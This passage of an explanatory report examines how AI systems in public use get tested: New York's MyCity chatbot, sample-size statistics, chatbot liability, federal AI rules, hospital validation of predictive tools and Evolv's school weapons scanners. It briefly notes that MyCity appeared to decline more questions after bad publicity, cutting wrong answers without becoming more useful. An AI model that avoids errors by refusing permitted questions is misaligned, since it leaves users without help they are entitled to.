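The auditors and OTI also disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 users rated the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors stressed that 71% of the ratings were negative, while OTI gave a figure close to the share of all questions that drew a negative rating, about 2%. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the chatbot failed, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, and users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

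The auditors also tried the chatbot. When they asked where a restaurant could leave its trash, it gave no information, but when they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. One of OTI's reports listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was.

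In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) published with the audit, OTI objected that the auditors relied on isolated examples and that generative AI can answer the same question in different ways. The first objection is partly fair, since the auditors acknowledge that their test results can't be generalized to all the chatbot's answers. The second doesn't excuse the problem it describes, because a business owner who asks once can't know which version of the answer they got. OTI also rejected a recommendation to probe the chatbot systematically for flaws, saying it already did this and reviewed responses every week.

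In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that by 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its beta test, which had lasted more than two years, had ended.

### Turning the stated purpose into questions

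In July 2026 Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, a guide to testing applications built on AI models. It came too late for MyCity, but most of its advice would have been practical in 2023. The guide recommends starting with the risks: what the system can do, how it might fail, what safeguards it has and what would happen if they failed. For MyCity, the main risk was that an owner would follow a wrong answer and break the law. The owner could then be fined, and a worker or tenant could lose much more.

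The test questions should reflect the system's purpose, cover every relevant topic and resemble the way people really use it. Singapore AISI suggests listing all the categories first and then choosing questions from each. The city named its categories, including regulations, incentives and ways to avoid fines, when it announced the chatbot. Testers could have divided these into narrower topics, such as permits, wages, tips, leases, waste and discrimination. Staff who answer the city's 311 information line or advise small businesses could have supplied real questions on each.

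The wording of the questions needs to vary too. Some landlords will ask whether they must accept Section 8 vouchers, the main federal form of housing assistance. Others will ask whether they can choose a tenant who pays the full rent personally, which raises the same legal point without mentioning vouchers. Users also misspell words, write in their second language and occasionally try to trick the system. The auditors' experience with "nyc" shows that even trivial variations are worth including.

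Each question then needs a reference answer to compare with the chatbot's. Lawyers who work on housing, employment and consumer rules should write these. Ideally, two would answer each question separately and a third would settle any disagreement. They should note the law they relied on and the date, because the right answer may change. They should also decide in advance which errors would be unacceptable. The finished test might resemble The Markup's questions.

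| Question | Reference answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take a share of my waiters' tips? | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage | Any answer that lets the owner keep tips |
| Can my café refuse cash? | No, under a city law passed in 2020 | Any answer that the choice is the owner's |
| Do I have to consider tenants with housing vouchers? | Yes, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives | "No", without the exception |

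Some questions have no safe short answer. For those, the reference answer can list what the chatbot must do, such as mention the need for a permit and refer the user to the right department.

### Copying the real set-up

Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system the same way its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. Testing GPT-3.5 alone would have left out MyCity's documents, search and instructions to the model. Testers should have used the public page or a copy with the same components.

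They should also have asked each question several times in separate conversations. If the chatbot answers a question correctly half the time, a tester who asks once has an even chance of missing the fault. Recording the model version and the documents in use would have let OTI repeat the test after each change. OTI had good reason to repeat it at least twice, when it moved to GPT-4 in 2024 and when it added material from the 311 service in March 2025.

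### Grading the answers

People are the most reliable graders, but they are slow. Simple rules can check for facts such as the current minimum wage, but they can't assess an explanation. A language model can grade longer answers quickly by comparing them with the reference answers. Singapore AISI warns that such a grader may be inconsistent and may share the biases of the system it is grading, and recommends testing its reliability.

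A city could check the automatic grader by having experts grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its grades. The useful measure is the grader's sensitivity, the share of wrong answers it catches, because accuracy can look high when most answers are right. If the experts find 20 wrong answers and the grader catches 16, it misses one in five. A measured failure rate of 4% would then mean a true rate probably nearer 5%, assuming the grader never fails a correct answer. If the sample contains few wrong answers, the experts can write more.

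The grades should distinguish correct, wrong, incomplete and missing answers. After the bad publicity, MyCity appeared to decline more questions, which would reduce the number of wrong answers without making the chatbot more useful. Reporting the four grades as shares of all the questions would also have prevented the later argument over how to calculate accuracy.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

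No general standard exists for how accurate a city's chatbot must be. Singapore AISI proposes two ways to set thresholds without one. The first is to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs overall. If one occurs, the developer must fix it and retest until it is resolved. For MyCity, an obvious example would be telling an owner that an illegal act is legal. Giving the wrong opening time for an office could instead count toward the overall score.

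The new test should include questions that the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise a programmer could add a rule that corrects the answer to the test question about tips, while the chatbot still gives the same bad advice to an owner who asks about gratuities.

For everything else, testers can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or people doing the same job. The city could have put the same questions to 311 staff, and asked business owners to find the answers with the search box on the existing website. Suppose staff get 285 of 300 questions right and the chatbot gets 270. The chatbot might still be worth having at night, when owners would otherwise have to wait, as long as none of its 30 errors is of the unacceptable kind. If it does no better than the search box, the city has little reason to pay for it.

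Comparing two versions on the same questions also shows which answers got worse. If a new model corrects 20 answers but gets five wrong that were right before, the score rises by 15, but one of the five new errors may matter more than all the others.

### How many questions are enough

Singapore AISI gives no figure for the number of questions, beyond advice to start with a small sample and then expand it. A standard calculation in statistics shows how much a clean result proves. If the system fails on a share p of all questions, the chance that it gets through n independent questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

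(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Questions answered without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So even if all 300 answers are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. More than 19,000 people had used MyCity's chatbot by September 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). If each had asked one question, a 1% failure rate would have meant about 190 wrong answers. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. A city that wants to rule out a rate above one dangerous answer in 1,000 needs to test about 3,000 questions with no failures.

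The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of those that users will ask. A set that covers every topic equally is not a random sample, because people may ask about permits far more often than about funeral prices. It is therefore best to use two sets, a random sample of real questions to estimate the failure rate and a set of deliberately difficult ones to look for unacceptable failures. The limit also applies only to the sample as a whole. If 30 of the 300 questions are about housing and the chatbot fails none of them, its failure rate on housing could still be almost 10%.

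The questions must also be independent. Suppose testers write ten versions of each of 30 questions. If the chatbot has the voucher rule wrong, it will probably fail all ten versions of that question, so the set is closer to 30 independent tests than 300, and the upper limit is closer to 10% than 1%. For the same reason, when ten of The Markup's staff all received the wrong answer about vouchers, they had found one fault rather than ten.

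A third assumption is that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 answers with no detected failures rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The last assumption is that nothing relevant changes after the test. A new model, new documents or a change in the law makes the old result less informative, and so can unintended drift.

It takes far fewer questions to show that a chatbot is bad than to show that it is good. If a chatbot fails on 10% of questions, a random sample of 30 will include at least one failure about 96% of the time. According to the auditors' figures, MyCity was still falling short on at least 7% of questions two years after its launch, so even a few dozen questions with good reference answers would probably have exposed problems. The larger test would not have taken much expert time either. If an expert needs 20 minutes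 to write each reference answer, 300 of them take 100 hours. An organisation without the skills to run a test can bring in an outside tester, and Singapore has a programme that pairs organisations with testers.

### From test results to a decision

Someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough, and testers from several UK government departments have written a framework that covers this step. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) describes nine groups of tests, ranging from checks on the data to monitoring after release. They cover fairness, resistance to attack, speed, and whether the AI works properly with the software around it. The amount of testing depends on the risk, so a tool that corrects typing errors needs much less than one that diagnoses illness.

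Near the end, real users try the system and reviewers consider its ethical effects. For major systems, the testers then usually write a formal report that recommends release, release with conditions or more work. The department records who approved the release. It should also know how to switch the system off and how long that takes.

A report like this would have given Foard something to show the council and given the auditors more than a single page. But the framework is guidance, which Boban calls "a living tool" rather than a rigid standard. Departments can adapt it to their own needs, so a department in a hurry could make it much weaker.

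### Who answers for a chatbot's mistakes

At a panel discussion in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned a case that Air Canada had just lost because its chatbot gave a customer bad information, and said, "That can't happen to government."

The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt used the airline's chatbot to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could pay the normal fare and claim the reduction after the trip. Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains that the chatbot also linked to a page that contradicted this. The airline refused the refund. According to Business Law Today, it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was elsewhere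 on its website.

Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal ruled against the airline for negligent misrepresentation. Lerners, a law firm, lists the five elements that it found:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- What it told Moffatt through the chatbot was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It had acted negligently in giving that information.
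- Moffatt relied on the information.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes the tribunal's reasoning that a chatbot, though interactive, is still just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for the information there. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages because the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate".

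The tribunal's reasoning would be a problem for a city in New York's position, because the MyCity page told users to check the answers against its links, and a link to the correct page did not protect Air Canada from liability. The requirement of reasonable care also makes testing relevant to liability. A deployer that has tested its chatbot thoroughly and kept the results has much more evidence that it was careful than one with a one-page summary, even if the chatbot later makes a mistake.

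The decision is not a strong precedent, however. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, notes that it comes from a low-level body and analyses the problem rather superficially. It does not bind New York courts, and suing a city raises different questions from suing an airline. New York also explicitly warned users not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal advice, and a court might give that warning some weight. The dispute was only between the airline and its customer, so the decision did not settle whether a deployer can recover its losses from the company that built the chatbot.

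Liability is also a weak substitute for testing, because it depends on someone discovering the mistake and deciding it is worth a claim. If an employer follows a chatbot's advice and keeps a waiter's tips, the waiter may never learn where the idea came from.

### A federal duty to test before use

US federal agencies have a more direct duty. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Its main aim is to speed up agencies' adoption of AI, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It can qualify even if a person oversees the decision.

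For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment in ways that reflect the results it expects in the real world. It must do so even if the supplier refuses to share its code, model or data, because it can put questions to the system and study the answers, or send the supplier test data and ask for the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that states the system's intended purpose and supports the expected benefit with specific measures or analysis. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes that agencies must then monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects. The memorandum replaced one issued under President Biden in 2024, which also required risk assessments and safeguards, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

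Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices. They must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary with the reasons.

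Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them. The agency must still let people choose whether to take part where possible, and follow the minimum practices where practicable. MyCity's chatbot would have had trouble qualifying because, although the city called it a pilot, it was open to everyone and ran for more than two years.

The memorandum does not apply to cities, and even a federal version of MyCity might not have had to meet its testing requirements. Its definition of "high-impact" seems to concern an agency's own decisions and actions, whereas a chatbot like MyCity gives information to people who then make their own decisions. An agency could argue that wrong advice about evictions falls outside the rule, even though a tenant could lose their home because of that advice. The memorandum also gives members of the public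 no rights they can enforce.

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified some of their uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Reclassification can be legitimate, since an agency may find that an AI tool has little influence on a decision. But it also removes the duty to test, and the agency that wants to use the tool decides whether to reclassify it. For some categories of use that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, officials must put their reasons for reclassifying in writing. Agencies must generally publish summaries of these decisions, so outsiders can look for uses that were reclassified without good reason.

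## Who checks AI tools in hospitals

The testing requirement in the White House memorandum applies to hospitals run by federal agencies, such as those of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Most US hospitals are private or belong to states, counties or cities, and no general federal rule requires anyone to test an AI tool on those hospitals' own patients. Vendors, hospitals, regulators and accreditors could each do some of the checking.

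| | What it has to do | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence if the tool is a medical device that needs clearance; until 28 December 2026, disclose how it tested predictive tools in certified health records | Testing at each customer's hospital |
| Hospital | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by its decision tools | Testing accuracy on its own patients |
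| FDA | Review the vendor's evidence on devices | Reviewing decision support that Congress has exempted |
| Accreditor | Inspect hospitals against its standards | Checking AI tools, since its AI guidance is voluntary |

The hospital's duty comes from a federal nondiscrimination rule for organisations that take federal health money. The rule concerns unequal treatment, so a hospital would not break it by using a tool that is equally inaccurate for every group of patients.

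### How many hospitals test their tools

The best-known figures come from a study by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 and based on a 2023 survey of 2,425 acute-care hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, mostly to forecast changes in inpatients' health. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, using data from their own hospital or health system.

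Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to have tested their models if they built their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system. Testing was less common at rural hospitals, at those in deprived areas and at "critical access" hospitals, which are small and remote, although these hospitals had the most reason to test. Nong points out that hospitals with less money tend to buy models off the shelf, and that the developer may have designed these for very different patients.

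The survey asked each hospital what share of its models it had evaluated, and the study's figures appear to count only hospitals that had tested most or all of them. The 39% of hospitals outside the 61% may therefore include some that tested a smaller share. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results from the same survey and the next one.

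| Share of hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Evaluated or monitored most or all models after installation | Not asked | 58% |
| Evaluated or monitored some or a few after installation | Not asked | 20% |

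In 2024, another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person has never heard of a test, it probably has little influence on which tools the hospital buys or keeps.

The improvement did not reach independent hospitals. Among hospitals in larger systems, the share that had tested most or all models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals it was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. But independent hospitals also use much less AI (37% of them, against 86% of system members), and fewer of them answered the survey. A rough count of the hospitals in the 2024 survey that used predictive AI without having tested most of it, or without knowing whether they had, looks like this:

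System members: 1,620 × 86% × 24% ≈ 334

Independent hospitals: 460 × 37% × 59% ≈ 100

Independent hospitals that use AI are much less likely to have tested it than hospitals in health systems, but among hospitals with largely untested tools, those in health systems outnumber independent ones by about three to one.

The survey probably makes local testing look more common than it is. A hospital could count a test that used data from anywhere in its health system, so a dozen smaller hospitals might all count one evaluation done at a large city hospital. That may explain part of the gap between system members and independent hospitals. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the tests, so a hospital that checked 50 old records would give the same answer as one that ran a silent test for six months. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, though Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences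 between respondents and nonrespondents.

In 2024, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI held more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. The most common were a special AI committee (66%) and department heads (60%). Several reviewers may catch more problems than one would, but each may assume that another has done the work.

These surveys asked about testing of predictive models only. They leave out much of the AI that hospitals use, as the title of *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* indicates. Generative tools draft text rather than produce a score, so a hospital can't check them with sensitivity and specificity alone.

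### Which tools the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. A tool is outside FDA review if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
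- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating illness.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that looks for tumours on a scan fails the first criterion, so it is a device. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and laboratory results the suggestion is based on can meet all four. Software that advises patients directly fails the third. CITI Program, which trains researchers and clinicians, describes such tools as generally "device territory".

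The fourth criterion is the hardest for predictive models to meet. A doctor can read a guideline and decide whether it fits the patient, but can't retrace how a large set of decision trees turned hundreds of entries in a record into a sepsis score. If the alarm is urgent, the doctor also has little time to try. The FDA's 2022 guidance lists an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device. Yet hundreds of hospitals had installed the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm, which did not have FDA clearance.

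The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. Critics of the old version, including the chair of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions that were not in the law, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The FDA had treated giving a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a reason to regulate software. In an important change, it now does not intend to enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the changes were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

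None of the four criteria concerns accuracy. A tool that is usually wrong can still be exempt, as long as a clinician can see why it made its recommendation. Congress relied on clinicians to catch errors, but people tend to accept a computer's suggestions without checking them (automation bias). In the Kenyan trial, however, clinicians often ignored good advice. A clinician who sees one patient at a time also can't measure a tool's error rate.

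FDA review is also narrower than a test of fitness for purpose. The agency assesses evidence that the manufacturer submits, which may come from only a few hospitals. It does not test the tool on each buyer's patients. Its policy on newer tools is still unsettled. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, hospitals and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments on generative AI in medical devices.

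### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), briefly required vendors to explain their models. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so most vendors seek it.

From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, known as source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, including who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its training data, its known risks, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. People often called this information a "model card" or compared it to a nutrition label. Developers also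 had to manage the tool's risks and plan how to maintain and monitor it.

The rule required disclosure but set no minimum accuracy. If it had existed in 2018, Epic could have met it by reporting the accuracy figures it already gave customers. But the section on training data might have revealed that Epic had trained the model on billing codes, a fact that outside researchers took years to bring to wide attention.

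In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the requirement as part of a broader rule, HTI-5. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC had wanted to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, including the one on decision support. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that the rule deletes the duties to display source attributes and to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from the Government Accountability Office.

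ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It estimated that the rule would save $1.55 billion, equivalent to about $108 million a year in perpetuity. But this estimate covers all the deleted criteria, not just the ones on AI. Hospitals that still want the information in the model cards will also have to spend time getting it.

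A large majority of commenters opposed the proposal to remove the model cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that choose, buy and oversee software. Their objection is convincing, because a committee may need to open a model card only once, before a purchase, and a count of how often doctors open the cards would miss that use.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. But the FDA had relaxed its policy nine months earlier, and Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside FDA review. The nondiscrimination rule is the only remaining federal check on those tools.

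### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that inspects and accredits most US hospitals, could fill some of the gap. Many hospitals rely on its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI.

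The guidance has seven parts, on governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, risk and bias, and staff training. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether they used patients like the hospital's own. It also advises hospitals to monitor the tool after installation, and to check tools that affect clinical decisions more closely than those that handle paperwork. Finally, it encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety incidents confidentially, so that they can learn from each other's failures.

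CHAI has its own model card, which a hospital can request now that the federal one is ending. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends asking for the card before starting any evaluation. The card covers the intended patients, known limitations and performance in different groups. If a vendor can't fill in the last part, the hospital learns that the vendor doesn't know how well its model works for each group.

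The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation. The Joint Commission could make local testing a condition of accreditation, but that would be hardest on small hospitals, many of which lack the staff to comply.

### Testing at every hospital or in shared laboratories

In 2023 Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" in the medical journal *JAMA*. These would be a few well-equipped centres that test AI tools for all hospitals. A laboratory would hold patient records from several hospitals, run a vendor's model on them and report how well the model performed overall and for different groups. Smaller hospitals could then use the results.

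The argument for testing at every hospital is that results differ widely between sites, as they did for Epic's first sepsis model. A laboratory's average would have misled many hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that most failures of predictive performance in health care are caused by differences between the patients a tool is tested on and those it is used on. Results also change over time. Scientific American describes an algorithm at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia that became less accurate during the pandemic, which no certificate issued beforehand could have shown. A laboratory also can't observe how nurses at a particular hospital respond to an alarm.

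The case for laboratories is that many hospitals would struggle to check AI tools themselves. In the survey, most independent hospitals with predictive AI had not tested most of it or didn't know whether they had. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends that a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model, but adds that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring. Many rural hospitals don't employ a data scientist. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that even the Mayo Clinic, a rich institution, spends far more on maintaining clinical AI than it expected.

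Small hospitals also have too few patients for a precise test. Suppose a critical access hospital admits 400 patients a year and 16 of them develop sepsis. If an alarm catches 10 of the 16, its measured sensitivity is 62.5%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. A large hospital group that found the same sensitivity across 1,600 cases could narrow the range to about 60% to 65%. The small hospital could narrow its own range a good deal by pooling records with ten similar hospitals, but not by hiring a data scientist.

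Shah has supported both approaches. In the same year as the *JAMA* proposal, he and others argued in *Nature Medicine* that hospitals should repeatedly validate models on their own patients instead of relying on validation elsewhere. The two positions are compatible because the tests measure different things. A laboratory can find out whether a model works well anywhere, how much it varies between hospitals and whether it fails some groups of patients, which would be enough to reject a bad product. Only the hospital can find out how many alarms its own staff would face at a given threshold. It can do this by running the model silently for a few weeks and having a clinician review some of the flagged patients, which doesn't require a large dataset.

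In 2024 several Republican members of Congress also objected to the laboratories, because CHAI's members included large technology companies and hospital groups that might end up judging smaller competitors. Nong and colleagues instead suggest money, technical support and stronger oversight, so that hospitals with few resources can evaluate tools themselves. This would keep the tests local, but a small hospital might still have too few patients to test a tool reliably.

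### What vendors owe hospitals after installation

By late 2026, hospital leaders were more worried about what happens after an AI tool is installed than before. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports on a discussion among hospital IT leaders in Los Angeles. Nearly every health system now has a committee and a validation study for new tools, but far fewer check 18 months later whether a tool has drifted or is still worth its cost. AI features added to software the hospital already owns may never go before the committee.

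Senior medical information officers at Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins want vendors to share the work of checking AI tools and to remain accountable once a tool is in use (Dyrda, 2026, *'AI is a living organism'*). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an American Medical Association brief that gives developers, health care organisations and physicians separate duties, so that a doctor does not answer alone for a faulty tool.

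Nonalgorithmic turns the demand into contract terms. A hospital's purchase agreement should require the vendor to provide the 31 source attributes, including the training data, validation results and monitoring plan, and to provide them again whenever it updates the model. The update requirement matters most, because a hospital can measure its own alarms but may not know that the vendor has changed the model behind them. Hospitals should also record how often staff override a tool and how long each review takes.

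The blog's example of why such records are useful comes from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%, which means they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These reversals may be mistakes by the AI, or it may simply pass doubtful cases to a person, but nobody could ask which without the records.

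Some tools fail in ways that an accuracy clause would not cover. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that hospitals have dropped tools because patients ignored them or because Epic added similar features to its own software. A contract could let the hospital leave early if few people use the tool.

Contracts also depend on bargaining power. A group of 50 hospitals can refuse to buy until a vendor agrees to disclose its validation results and report every update. An independent rural hospital probably can't, especially if the vendor also supplies its health records system, as it does for most hospitals that use predictive AI. The federal rule gave both the same information without negotiation.

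## Weapons scanners sold to schools, and the law on false claims

School districts, like small hospitals, often buy AI systems they have little capacity to test. By 2024 more than 800 US schools had installed Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that its maker, Evolv Technologies, sold as a way to find weapons without the delays of a metal detector. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, then accused the company of making false or unsupported claims about the scanner. Misleading claims are communication failures in the taxonomy of AI failures described earlier, but the scanner had also missed weapons.

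### What Evolv claimed and what schools found

People walk between the scanner's two towers without stopping or emptying their pockets. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). Software then tries to tell weapons from harmless things such as keys and laptops. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* quotes Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, as saying that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

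According to the FTC, Evolv also told customers that Express was faster and more accurate than a metal detector, gave fewer false alarms and cut labour costs by 70%. These claims are hard to meet together because customers choose the scanner's sensitivity, and a more sensitive setting catches more weapons but also stops more people carrying laptops.

In March 2022, the school board in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on the system for 13 schools. On 31 October, a student carried a large knife into Proctor High School and stabbed another student several times. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that, according to someone who saw the security footage, the attacker had walked through the scanner. The district replaced Proctor's scanners with ten metal detectors but said it couldn't afford to replace them at the other 12 schools. Staff at those schools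 later found three more knives because people reported them. The students who had carried them said they had walked straight through the scanners.

After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023 Evolv offered a new setting meant to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and possibly require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that students could send harmless items around the scanner. The FTC said this made Express more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

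Many schools were nevertheless happy with Express. For *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman interviewed security directors who praised its speed and said it had found guns. A sister company of their publisher had invested in Evolv's shares, but they also obtained records and surveys from schools. In Alexandria, Virginia, weapons-related incidents fell by 71% during a pilot. In Prince William County, the scanners found no guns in their first school year, and the number of other weapons fell by 72%. The scanners may have deterred students from bringing weapons. But the number of weapons found would also fall if the scanners missed them, so a district can't tell from that number alone whether its schools have become safer.

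### The stadium test behind the marketing

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, field-tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Its public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. Evolv advertised the result as validation by a "fully independent third party".

A longer private report scored the scanner's detection of large knives at 1.3 out of 3. Express missed them in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%). With so few attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 60%, but even 25% would contradict a claim to detect every weapon. The evaluators recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

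The public score was high partly because it averaged many things besides weapons detection. *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, from the security-equipment research firm IPVM, reports that the criteria included working LED lights and an icon showing whether the scanner was connected. If a product scores 2.9 on each of 29 other criteria and 1.3 on finding knives, its average is 2.85. The overall score lacks construct validity, because a buyer would take it to measure how well the scanner finds weapons.

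IPVM also obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. Evolv had paid NCS4 for the test, drafted the scoring criteria and commented on at least 14 versions of the report. An Evolv executive used tracked changes to delete the statement that the scanner was "incapable of detecting every knife". NCS4 replied that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. NCS4 also described its reports as records of observation, not "a validation of capabilities", which contradicts how Evolv had advertised the result.

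Evolv said it kept the details private because a public list of what the scanner misses would help an attacker. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but not against telling buyers. Evolv said it shared the private report with customers and prospective customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. WCNC reported that Columbus City Schools, in the city where the test took place, told a local television station it had not received a copy before buying its scanners.

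Even an accurately reported stadium score would not have shown whether the scanner suited a school. Stadium staff worry most about guns and mass attacks, but some students bring knives. Students also carry laptops and ring binders every day, which few fans bring to a stadium. Utica's superintendent concluded that Evolv had designed the system for arenas and that it was "not adequate or practical for school use".

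### The New York subway pilot

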